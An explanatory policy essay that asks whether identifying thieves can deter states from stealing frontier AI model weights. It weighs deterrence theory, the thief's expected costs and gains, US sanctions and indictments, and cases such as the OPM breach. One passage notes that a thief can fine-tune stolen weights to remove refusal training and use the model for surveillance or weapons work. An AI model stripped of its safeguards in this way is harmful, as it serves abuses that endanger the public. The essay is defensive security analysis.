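# Whether attribution can deter states from stealing AI model weights

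## Model weights, theft by states and the logic of deterrence

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The developer runs text and other data through the model, compares its outputs with the ones wanted, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly until the outputs improve. A finished model consists of its weights and a much smaller program that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. In a 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND, an American policy research institute, described them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

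The companies behind the most capable models, often called frontier models, mostly keep the weights secret and let customers query the models over the internet. A foreign state might prefer to steal the weights. Better computer security would make that harder. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an intrusion or theft, might deter a state from trying if it expected to be exposed. But states have long stolen one another's secrets knowing they would be suspected, so the idea needs support beyond intuition.

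### What the weights are worth to a thief

Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in graphics processor (GPU) memory, describes them as the developer's whole investment in executable form, which a competitor could reuse, adapt or sell access to "at negligible marginal cost".

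That is true of copying a large model but misleading about running one, because every query uses chips and electricity that a thief has to pay for like anyone else. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty list of attackers' motives, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not undercut OpenAI's prices with OpenAI's own model, because it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale. Selling a stolen model to the public is therefore a poor reason for a state to steal it.

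The better reasons involve uses that outsiders would not see. Banerjee sees decent value in early access to an unreleased model. If such a model made AI research inside the company go five times as fast, a lagging country that ran a stolen copy in its own laboratories could get the same speedup and perhaps overtake. Banerjee made up the factor of five, but the argument requires only a large speedup. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, similarly estimates that a successful thief "could erase potentially years of technological advantage".

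A state might also want a model that does not refuse requests. Developers train their models to turn down certain requests, but much of that training is stored in the weights, so a thief can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen examples) until it stops refusing. Banerjee mentions mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as uses for such a model. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push developers toward caution. They also note that attackers can study weights they hold to find flaws in similar closed models, so a stolen copy might help its holder attack the original while other people are using it.

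The value of stolen weights to a state depends on what it could get without stealing. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so a theft gains the state only the stolen model's advantage over the best of these open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. Banerjee assumes a lead of a couple of months and therefore doubts that another government would pay much for stolen weights, though a price above $100 million is conceivable. A lead of months could matter enormously if AI is speeding up AI research, but otherwise rather little. The weights also reveal the model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it, so the thief gets a model that will become outdated without gaining the ability to make the next one. Banerjee concedes, however, that an intruder skilled enough to take the weights has probably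 taken many of the training secrets too.

A state that has stolen the weights then has to run the model. Serving a few hundred analysts in a ministry takes far fewer chips than running thousands of copies around the clock to do research, which is the use with the largest payoff. The state also needs engineers who can spread a very large model over many processors, fine-tune it, and supply the software that runs the weights if the intruders did not steal that too. China has many such engineers. It also has less need to steal weights than most states, since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish some of the strongest open-weight models.

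### Whether it has happened

No theft of a frontier model's weights, by a state or anyone else, appears to have been publicly confirmed. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any model's weights, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

A case in October 2026 came closer. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, suffered two intrusions that month. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quoted the company as saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. A Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*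 (2026), specified unfinished model weights. Outsiders did therefore reach model weights, but the weights came from customers' half-trained models. The company linked the first breach to criminals, and none of these reports named a state as the culprit or a frontier developer as the victim.

The most prominent accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies capability through ordinary queries, without taking the weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September the American security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

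The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and a developer or government that does notice may have reasons to keep quiet. The defences are also too weak for the lack of reports to be reassuring. Research that Bengio and colleagues cite indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and some developers have made no public security commitments at all. Serving a model to customers adds to the exposure. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters, while serving spreads the same unchanging weights across rented chips and shared data centres in many places.

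### Three questions inside "attribution"

If a developer does discover a theft, people who ask for attribution may be asking any of three questions, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

Investigators use intrusion forensics to identify who broke in. They examine access logs, malicious code, the servers that the intruders used, and habits or tools that match earlier break-ins. When the AI company Fireworks was breached twice in October, the public got a firmer answer about who was behind the first breach than the second. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that Unit 42 traced the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. Claims Journal noted that the company had given no information about who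 was responsible for the second breach, which happened a little over two weeks later.

Forensics may identify a group of hackers without showing which state, if any, directed them. The group might work for an intelligence service, sell to one, or steal on its own account in a country that tolerates it. To find out which, an investigator usually needs intelligence such as intercepted messages, human sources, or access to the other side's networks. Governments have these, but companies mostly do not. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about defence, that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence. A developer may therefore be sure that its weights were stolen and still depend on its government to identify who ordered the theft.

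A weight fingerprint is evidence that a model now in use derives from the stolen one. It is a feature, natural or planted, of a model's weights or behaviour that also shows up in models derived from it. Banerjee describes a planted fingerprint, in which the developer trains the model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret passphrase and to nothing else. If a suspicious model later appears on the market, the developer enters the passphrase and checks whether the model responds that way.

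The test works only if outsiders can access the suspect model. A state that sells access or publishes the weights exposes itself to the test, and Banerjee thinks governments are unlikely to publish for that reason, since public knowledge of the theft would damage them diplomatically. If a state keeps the model inside a closed research cluster, outsiders cannot enter the passphrase. Closed research is also the most valuable use of stolen weights, so fingerprints will tend to catch the less valuable uses and miss this one, unless a spy or a leak brings out a copy.

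Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A fingerprint match can show that one model was derived from another, but not who stole the weights, since the government running the copy may have bought it from the thief. A government may also know exactly which unit of which foreign service broke in without knowing whether anyone ever ran the model.

A government that has identified a thief can protest through diplomatic channels or retaliate in secret without publicly naming it. Public attribution, in which a government or company openly names the party it holds responsible, can expose the sources behind the finding and may draw a flat denial. China dismissed the American distillation claims within days, as ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). But some punishments, such as a criminal indictment or sanctions that allies join,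 require evidence that people outside the intelligence services can examine.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

The theory linking attribution to deterrence dates from the early nuclear age. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways to discourage an attack, most fully in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment means threatening to retaliate after an attack. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail or to gain little. In the military setting Snyder wrote about, a threat to bomb the attacker's cities was punishment, and an army able to hold the ground under attack was denial.

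For weights, punishment might mean sanctions, indictments, restrictions on chip exports or a retaliatory cyber operation. Denial means security good enough to keep the thief out, or measures that make a stolen copy of little use. Denial does not require knowing who the thief is.

Deterrence by punishment does require attribution, and the economist Thomas Schelling's work explains what else it requires. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling treated the power to hurt as a form of bargaining power. Threatened harm persuades the other side only if they believe it will come if they act and will not come if they refrain. The first condition is credibility. The second gets less attention but matters a good deal for attribution, because a state that expects sanctions whether or not it steals has no reason to hold back. A victim that accuses the wrong party, or accuses everybody, therefore weakens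 its own threat.

Schelling and Snyder wrote mostly about attackers whose identity would be obvious. That assumption does not hold for network intrusions, so attribution became a problem for deterrence.

### The thief's calculation

A simple inequality shows where identification enters. A state that weighs expected gains against expected costs goes ahead with the theft if

s·V − c > q·r·P

Here s is the chance that the operation succeeds, V is the value of the weights to the state, and c is the cost of the operation. The chance that the victim identifies the thief is q, the chance that punishment follows identification is r, and the harm that punishment would do to the thief is P. All six are the thief's own estimates, made before the operation, so even an excellent method of identification does not deter a thief who has never heard of it.

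The following figures are illustrative rather than measured. Suppose V = $5 billion, s = 0.5, c = $0.1 billion and P = $2 billion. The thief's expected gain is 0.5 × 5 − 0.1, or $2.4 billion. Suppose also that the victim is already fairly good at identifying intruders (q = 0.7) but seldom does much about it (r = 0.1). The expected penalty is then 0.7 × 0.1 × 2, or $0.14 billion.

| Case | q | r | Expected penalty ($ billion) | Expected gain less penalty ($ billion) |
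|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 2.26 |
| Certain identification | 1 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| Likelier punishment | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Both changes | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Identification and punishment both certain | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Perfect identification adds $0.06 billion to the expected penalty. Raising the chance of punishment from one in ten to one in two, without better identification, adds $0.56 billion. Neither change comes close to offsetting the $2.4 billion gain, and with these figures the theft would still pay even if identification and punishment were both certain. With perfect identification and a one-in-ten chance of punishment, the punishment would have to cost the thief more than $24 billion to outweigh the gain.

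The gap between the two improvements depends partly on the starting point. Because q and r are multiplied to give the penalty, a 10 per cent rise in either has the same effect. But q, at 0.7, can rise by less than half before it reaches certainty, while r, at 0.1, can rise tenfold. If a thief expected to go unidentified, with q at 0.05, say, better identification could increase the penalty far more. Much of the case for better attribution therefore depends on how likely states already think they are to be identified, which is a factual question.

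Because the probabilities are multiplied, better identification adds more to deterrence when punishment is likely. Raising the probability of identification from 0.7 to 1 adds $60 million to the expected penalty when r is 0.1, $300 million when r is 0.5, and nothing when r is zero. It also changes the thief's decision only within a narrow range. With r at 0.1 and the other figures unchanged, certain identification deters a theft that would otherwise go ahead only if the weights are worth between $480 million and $600 million. The thief would already be deterred from stealing less valuable weights, and would steal more valuable ones even if identification were certain. With r at 0.5, the range is higher and wider, from $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion.

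Denial lowers s, the probability that an attempted theft succeeds. If the penalty stays at its starting value, theft stops being worthwhile once s falls below about 0.05. The defender therefore has to defeat roughly nineteen attempts in twenty, which is difficult against a capable state. A stronger threat would make this standard less demanding. If identification were certain and punishment followed half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.22.

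The inequality simplifies by putting diplomatic and military consequences into dollars, treating a government as a single rational decision-maker, and covering only one theft. Banerjee points out that developers would probably tighten their security after discovering a theft, so a thief might have only one good chance, though Banerjee suspects there would be many. Discovery could therefore make later thefts harder for a state even if no one punished it. Using a single q also hides the differences between kinds of evidence. Forensics can expose a failed attempt, whereas a fingerprint helps only after a theft has succeeded and the model has turned up somewhere outsiders can test it.

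Better attribution directly raises only q in the inequality. The main dispute is whether it also raises r indirectly. If leaders fail to punish mostly because they are unsure who is responsible, or cannot convince allies and courts, then better attribution would raise both. If they fail to punish because they fear retaliation, want a trade agreement, or run the same kind of operation themselves, even perfect proof would leave r about the same.

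## The case that an identified thief can be punished and so deterred

The case for punishment rests on how much weights are worth. A government that ignores thousands of small intrusions might spend heavily to identify who took a frontier model, and might then retaliate. Both the chance of identification (q) and the chance that punishment follows (r) could therefore be much higher for weights than for the average stolen file. If so, the failure of threats to stop everyday hacking is weak evidence that they would fail to stop the theft of weights.

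### The missing return address

The standard objection to cyber deterrence used to be that nobody could tell who had attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. Intruders can work through hijacked computers in several countries and borrow other groups' tools.

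Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, replied that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas the objection treats it as something investigators either achieve or don't. Technical staff work out how the intruders got in. Analysts combine those findings with other intelligence and test rival explanations, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Confidence tends to fall over these steps, because code can show how an intrusion worked but rarely who ordered it.

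Investigators can regain some of that confidence by using evidence from outside the network. In 1998 American officials discovered Moonlight Maze, a long series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies. They began with forensic data, then drew on intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Companies can sometimes identify hackers without such sources. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike connected a hacker's alias to a named man through registration data, then used the man's online photographs to place him at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

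According to Rid and Buchanan, the quality of attribution depends on the investigators' resources, the time they have and the intruder's skill. Governments spend more money and political capital on more damaging cases. This favours the defender of something as valuable as weights, provided that the defender notices the theft. An intrusion that does no obvious damage may not be properly investigated, and copying weights does no immediate damage. A developer that sees its weights being copied out will get all the help it can, but if it sees only an unusual login, it may just change a password.

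Exposure can end a spying campaign even without punishment. Rid and Buchanan report that the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language espionage campaign, dismantled it within an hour of the security firm Kaspersky publishing its findings. The hackers behind another campaign, Icefog, also withdrew. Kaspersky had not named even a suspected country, so they were probably protecting their tools and methods. But a thief who already has the weights can accept losing access to the victim's systems. Rid and Buchanan also warn that states may stop fearing exposure if nothing happens to those who are caught. Their argument therefore supports the claim that thieves can be identified, but not that identification is enough to deter them.

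### Why threats might work best for the most valuable targets

In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay used the link between value and effort to explain why small anonymous cyberattacks are common and large ones are rare.

Lindsay argues that the failure to deter petty attacks is weak evidence about whether serious ones can be deterred. Tracing an intrusion takes money and skilled people, and retaliation costs more, so victims rarely do either over a defaced website or a stolen list of passwords, and attackers can keep committing such offenses. But a victim that has lost something vital will pay for a long investigation and has a strong reason to respond.

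The attacker's difficulties also grow with the value of the target. Important systems tend to have better defences and unusual designs, so intruders need more reconnaissance, special tools, a way to test them, and often weeks or months inside the network. More people take part, and each step may leave a trace. Rid and Buchanan explain, for example, that the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, needed detailed technical information about the plant and probably centrifuges of the same model to practise on. Few governments could have managed that, which narrowed the list of suspects.

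An attacker who foresees this will leave the most valuable targets alone or attempt something smaller. Lindsay concludes that deterrence works where it is needed most and usually fails everywhere else. On this view, deterrence can succeed even though many minor intrusions happen every day, because attackers are staying below the level at which victims retaliate.

Lindsay claims that as V rises in the inequality s·V − c > q·r·P, the cost of the operation and the chances of identification and punishment rise too. In the earlier example, where an identified thief was punished only one time in ten, even a thief sure of being identified would go ahead if the penalty were below $24 billion. If the value of the weights raised q to 0.9 and r to 0.8, a penalty of a little over $3.3 billion would be enough to deter the theft. That is still a heavy penalty, but a large economy could plausibly impose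 it.

Large cyberattacks are rare, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025), a Microsoft-funded paper on cyber deterrence, suggests attackers may be avoiding the most severe operations because they expect consequences. But states may also have refrained from blacking out one another's cities because they had no reason to do so in peacetime, or because it is hard.

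### Whether the theft of weights fits

Weight theft has some of the features that Lindsay's argument requires. The files are large. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. The intruders have to find the files, gain permission to read them and get them out past whatever monitoring the developer has. If they succeed, their government has to set up the model and give people access to it, any of whom might reveal the theft.

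A simple operation can sometimes breach a valuable target, though. In 2011 hackers broke into RSA, a security firm whose login system governments and businesses relied on. Rid and Buchanan write that the breach began with an email to small groups of junior employees, one of whom retrieved it from the junk folder and opened the attachment. The stolen material reportedly helped intruders get into the defence company Lockheed Martin.

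More recent evidence supports this. Healey (2026) notes in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests* that groups made up mostly of teenagers and people in their early twenties have repeatedly broken into well-defended companies, including Microsoft, with only modestly sophisticated attacks. The fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 took data out within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. Defenders have also improved. They discovered 61.6 per cent of incidents within 30 days in 2025, up from 31 per cent in 2018, but a thief who needs only an hour will have left long before the 30 days are up.

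Healey nonetheless accepts Lindsay's account of high-end operations against the best-defended targets. Whether an AI company is one of those targets depends on its own security. If a developer is careless, even a model worth billions is easy to steal, and the thief may leave few traces. Better security makes theft harder, and it also makes punishment more likely because it forces the thief into a long, complicated operation that investigators can reconstruct.

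The larger difficulty is that Lindsay was explaining attacks that provoke retaliation. When an attack shuts down a power station, the government knows at once and the public expects it to respond. When someone copies model weights, the victim's own copy still works, and the victim loses a future advantage. A state that uses a cyberattack to extract a concession also has to make a demand, which reveals something about its identity. A state that steals weights wants nothing more from the victim, so it can stay silent indefinitely.

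Lindsay's later work makes the fit look worse. In *Age of Deception* (2025), which Healey reviews, Lindsay treats cyber operations mainly as a new form of the old contest between intelligence services and describes network intrusions as "threatening yet tolerated". If governments see weight theft the same way, they may identify the thief and then do little, which would leave q high and r low.

But governments have some choice about what they tolerate. The United States spies for its own national security but objects when states steal commercial secrets for their companies. That distinction was behind its 2014 indictment of five Chinese army officers and its 2015 agreement with China. Stolen weights could serve both purposes, since an intelligence ministry could use a model to sort intercepted messages while a favoured company used the same copy to build products. The United States could announce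 that it will punish the theft of frontier weights whatever the thief does with them. Other states would then have to judge whether it had suitable penalties and would use them.

### The available penalties and the proof they require

Theft over a network can be punished without hacking back, as the political scientist Joseph Nye points out in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017). Most of the penalties available to the United States are legal or economic. They differ a good deal in whom the government has to identify and how strong its proof has to be.

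| Penalty | Whom the government must identify | Proof required | Main weakness against a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal indictment | Particular people or companies | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Defendants abroad can stay out of reach |
| Sanctions under Executive Order 13694 | Those responsible for the theft, or firms that knowingly receive or use the stolen secrets | An official finding, which can rest partly on classified evidence | The provisions on trade secrets focus on commercial gain |
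| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Foreign people or firms that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets | A finding that the president reports to Congress | The president can waive the sanctions |
| Entity List | An organisation acting, or likely to act, against American security or foreign policy interests | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | It hurts only those that need American goods or technology |
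| Covert or military response | The responsible state and something worth striking | Enough to convince the president and advisers | Retaliation and escalation |

An indictment requires the most specific evidence because prosecutors have to connect particular people to the theft. To win a conviction, they also have to prove the case in open court, which may expose intelligence sources. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison under American law. That may frighten an employee in California who is thinking of copying the weights for a foreign service, but the main penalty for an indicted officer in Shanghai or Moscow is losing the chance to travel abroad.

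Sanctions require less public evidence than a prosecution. Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the American assets of people behind significant malicious cyber activity and bar Americans from dealing with them. If the targets sue, the government can show its classified evidence to the judge alone. The order also covers firms that knowingly use stolen trade secrets, even if someone else did the hacking. But those provisions focus on commercial or competitive advantage, so they apply more clearly to a company that sells a stolen model than to a ministry that runs one in secret.

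The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, goes further in one respect, because it requires the president to report to Congress on foreigners who knowingly took part in or benefited from significant thefts of American trade secrets, and to sanction them. For a company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve that includes freezing its assets and cutting it off from American bank loans. This obligation ought to raise r, although the president's power to waive the sanctions reduces the effect.

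Weight fingerprints could help enforce the rules on beneficiaries, because a match between a company's model and the stolen one would be good evidence that the company had benefited, even if nobody ever found out who broke in. Prosecutors and sanctions officials would still have to show that the company knew where the weights came from. That might be easy if nobody had ever offered the model for sale, and harder if a middleman had passed it off as original work.

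The case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese maker of memory chips, suggests that the American government can badly hurt a firm that depends on American equipment without being able to prove a theft in court. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Jinhua on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Within days the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing the company of stealing secrets from its American competitor Micron. American suppliers pulled out and Jinhua's plans for production fell apart. A federal judge acquitted the company in 2024 for lack of proof, more than five years after the listing took effect. A listing would do less harm in AI, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and a thief there would have little more to lose.

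Covert retaliation has no fixed standard of public proof, and the United States holds that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence before responding. But the law does restrict the response. A state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, only against a breach of international law, and governments disagree about whether spying is one. According to the Stimson Center, states are also often reluctant to use countermeasures or to admit to them. Military force in self-defence requires an armed attack, and copying a file falls far short of one.

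Of these penalties, only a criminal conviction requires the government to prove its case in open court. A president who was privately certain that a foreign service had stolen a frontier model could impose sanctions within weeks. If American leaders seldom punish such thefts, American law is not the reason, though a shortage of public proof may make the decision harder politically.

### A deterrence strategy for AI

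*AI Security Priorities* proposes settling these decisions before a theft happens. It calls for a national AI deterrence strategy that would commit the United States to particular kinds of response if a state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. It argues that a foreign government could now reasonably regard the risk as acceptable, because private companies own the weights and Washington has never indicated how it would respond to a theft.

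Experts at a workshop for the project rated deterrence the most important of 68 candidate priorities, by a very thin margin. (The heading of the relevant section ranks it tenth, but the scores and both summary tables put it first.) Participants scored each idea from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted a 5 to 100 points, a 4 to 10, a 3 to 1 and a 2 to zero. Deterrence averaged 46.89 points, and the runner-up, sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, averaged 46.75.

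That average is possible only if nine of the fourteen participants scored the idea, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of the participants who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, it would have dropped to seventh. The scorers also disagreed about it more than about any other idea in the top ten. So the ranking is evidence that several well-placed people consider deterrence very important, but they were not asked whether it would succeed.

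The strategy would consist of two documents. A detailed and largely classified policy would set out how American agencies should respond to different hostile acts, and a short public declaration would warn other governments. Responses would depend on the severity of the act, so stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre and coercing an employee could bring different penalties. The public version would leave the exact penalties vague to keep the president's options open. No office is currently responsible for writing either document, and the strategy would need the agreement of the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies.

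*AI Security Priorities* holds that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, often to the specific group. Proving this credibly in public is harder, which lets the accused state deny everything. The strategy would therefore have to establish how the United States will act on its findings when that state disputes them. If this is right, q is already fairly high for the United States, and the proposal is mostly an attempt to raise r.

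The Stimson Center says such a threat works only if it is credible and the target knows which acts would trigger it. A government that tries to deter everything will almost certainly fail. The Stimson Center therefore accepts less vagueness than *AI Security Priorities* does, arguing that when governments leave their limits unclear, adversaries keep probing until something provokes a serious response.

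Vagueness about the penalty does less harm than vagueness about the offence. A declaration could state that the United States will punish any government that steals the weights of a frontier model, and still leave open whether the punishment will be sanctions or something harsher. *AI Security Priorities* warns that singling out AI systems could advertise their value and vulnerability. For weights that seems a small risk, since every capable intelligence service already knows how valuable they are. A greater risk is that a theft comes to light and the president does nothing, which would make the next threat harder to believe.

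The United States might still fail to act after writing a strategy, because the reasons for inaction would remain. The Stimson Center observes that policymakers often decide the downsides of meaningful penalties for them outweigh the benefits of deterrence, and that states avoid punishing espionage harshly because they do not want the same punishment for their own spying. A declared policy helps with the first problem by making inaction embarrassing. It does little about the second unless the United States can persuade others that stealing weights is different from the spying it does itself.

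### Threatening to sabotage the stolen model

A more drastic threat appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is about to gain overwhelming power through it, and that this prospect should discourage anyone from seeking such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The possible measures escalate from covert interference with a training run to open cyberattacks on data centres and then physical strikes on them.

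The threat is aimed at bids for dominance and would have to be adapted to cover the theft of weights. A victim might warn that it will disrupt any data centre running its stolen model. Unlike sanctions, this would reduce what the thief gains, so it combines punishment with denial. However, the victim would have to know where the copy was running, which is harder to establish than who took it. Even if the victim wrecked the data centre, weights on a backup drive would survive. The scheme also depends on espionage, since a state has to know about a rival's project before it can threaten it, so it fits poorly with a policy of punishing spies.

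The main objection is that the most damaging threats are hard to believe. Bombing a data centre in China or Russia would be an act of war against a nuclear power, which could retaliate against the many data centres in the United States. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government might accept that danger if it expected to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence. A government that has lost a lead of some months has much less reason to accept it, and a strike would not restore the lead. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat, but the thief can repair the damage and may blame faulty equipment unless the saboteur claims responsibility, which risks retaliation.

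## The case for blocking theft because threats do not stop espionage

Governments have seldom punished one another harshly for spying. If they treat the theft of model weights the same way, better attribution will do little to deter it. Developers and governments that accept this argument will spend money on keeping thieves out and making stolen copies less useful.

### Why governments put up with spying

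No treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and most countries spy on others even though they outlaw spying on themselves. In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, a 2009 study for RAND, Martin Libicki excluded spying from the definition of a cyberattack, partly because the owner of a copied file can still use it and partly because the law of war rarely treats espionage as grounds for war. Spying is also so hard to detect that a victim could punish it only occasionally, and harsh penalties are less credible when the crime usually goes unnoticed. Since everyone spies, a state that threatens to punish others for it looks foolish or hypocritical unless it is powerful enough to get away with it, and Libicki doubted that even the United States was.

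In June 2015, the United States disclosed that intruders had copied files from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees. The files covered more than 21 million people and included background checks for security clearances. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. According to Federal News Network's *U.S. intelligence chief calls China ‘leading suspect’ in OPM breach*, he was the first person in the administration to publicly name a suspect.

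Clapper then said of the suspect, "You've got to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," and added that the United States would not hesitate to do the same, according to PJ Media's *Director of National Intelligence* (2015). Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, called the records a legitimate target and said he would have taken the Chinese equivalent without asking permission. Techdirt's *US Intelligence Community's Cavalier Attitude Towards OPM Hack* reports that Clapper later distinguished this theft, before the Senate, from the theft of company secrets to help a foreign industry.

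Two months before the OPM breach was disclosed, the Defense Department had announced that the United States would retaliate against cyberattacks of significant consequence. *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach*, a commentary from Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, argues that Washington could not legitimately punish China for spying that the United States also did. Clapper expected such thefts to continue until they carried a penalty, but officials worried about the unintended consequences of imposing one. *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015) reports that, in the meantime, he wanted the government to pay more attention to defence.

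The case is good evidence that a government can be fairly sure who stole from it and still hold back. It is weaker evidence about whether proof would make a difference, because the United States never formally accused China. Clingendael suggests that Washington either lacked reliable evidence or could not reveal it without damaging its sources. Better public evidence might therefore have made some difference, but the reasons Clapper and Hayden gave would have applied equally if China had admitted the theft.

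Hayden's test makes it hard to treat weights as a special case, because an American intelligence chief who could copy the weights of a secret Chinese military model would surely do it. The usual American objection to commercial theft applies if a state gives stolen weights to its own companies, but it is much less persuasive if a spy agency keeps them for itself.

Hypocrisy is not the only reason for inaction. *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) lists disruptive attacks that Iran and North Korea carried out on American and allied companies between 2012 and 2014, including the Sony Pictures attack. These were not espionage. The United States identified the attackers and was far stronger than either country, but this did not prevent the attacks. Blagden does not conclude that deterrence is hopeless, because the damage was small.

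### How a spy agency responds to punishment

If the United States had punished China for the personnel theft, it would have had to make clear whether the offence was spying at all, taking so much, or being so brazen about it. Libicki thought a ban on all spying would be the easiest position to state and the least likely to be accepted. The victim would also have to decide how big a theft deserves a response, and the cost of producing the stolen information is a poor guide to its value to the thief. The victim would then struggle to tell whether the punishment had worked, since a spy agency can promise to stop but keep spying, or defy the victim in public but quietly stop.

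Libicki's most pessimistic prediction is that punishment would mainly make spies better at spying. If hired amateurs got an agency into trouble, it might bring the work in house, leave fewer traces, and drop less valuable targets to pursue the best ones quietly. This would be bad for AI developers because frontier weights are among the most valuable things an agency could steal. The agency would probably give up other thefts first, and its next attempt on the weights would be harder to trace. Punishing one theft would therefore lower the chance of identification (q) for the next. But it would also raise the cost of the operation (c), since careful work is slow and needs skilled people, so it would still deter a little.

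Much of Libicki's broader scepticism concerns hacking back. A state that hacks back cannot be sure what its attack will do. It cannot disarm an opponent whose hackers need little more than computers and a connection, and the opponent will repair the flaws that the first attack exposed, making a second attack harder. These doubts do not apply to sanctions or prosecutions, and Libicki thought the United States might want to exhaust diplomatic, economic and legal measures first. Separately, he preferred defence because intruders can only use routes that the system itself provides, so its owner can in principle close them.

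### Dissuasion without a culprit

Nye describes four ways to dissuade a state from doing harm through computer networks: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Entanglement means the attacker depends on the victim, so an attack would hurt the attacker too. In 2009, for example, the Chinese army urged its government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan, but China's central bank persuaded the government not to because the sale would also cost China dearly. Norms work by damaging the reputation of a state that breaks them, so other states need at least some idea of who did it. Denial and entanglement work whether or not anyone can identify the attacker.

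Economic entanglement does little to deter the theft of weights. An attack on the American power grid would hurt an economy that China trades with, but copying weights harms nothing that China relies on. Norms are not much more promising. Nye would base them on forbidden targets, such as civilian infrastructure, which the United States wants states not to damage in peacetime, but copying weights damages no infrastructure. A rule against it would have to restrict spying, and for now it would mostly protect American companies, so other governments would have little reason to agree to it.

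For weights, the main options are punishment and denial, and Nye favours using both. Good defences keep out most unsophisticated intruders and make the rest spend time and money, but some operations by a major power's intelligence agencies will still succeed.

### Persistent engagement

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think deterrence is the wrong approach to everyday hacking. Harknett told an interviewer in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, whereas something is always happening in computer networks. Fischerkeller argued in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) that this is because networks are so interconnected that rivals are constantly in contact. States that waited for their threats to work therefore lost ground to states that kept hacking.

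In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021) accept that threats seem to prevent cyberattacks as destructive as armed attacks. They note that below that level, American strategy had prioritized deterrence for about 15 years, while hostile campaigns had become more frequent, larger and more sophisticated. They argue that the United States should find and close its own weaknesses before rivals exploit them, while continually exploiting theirs. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, adopted a version of this approach in 2018 under the name persistent engagement.

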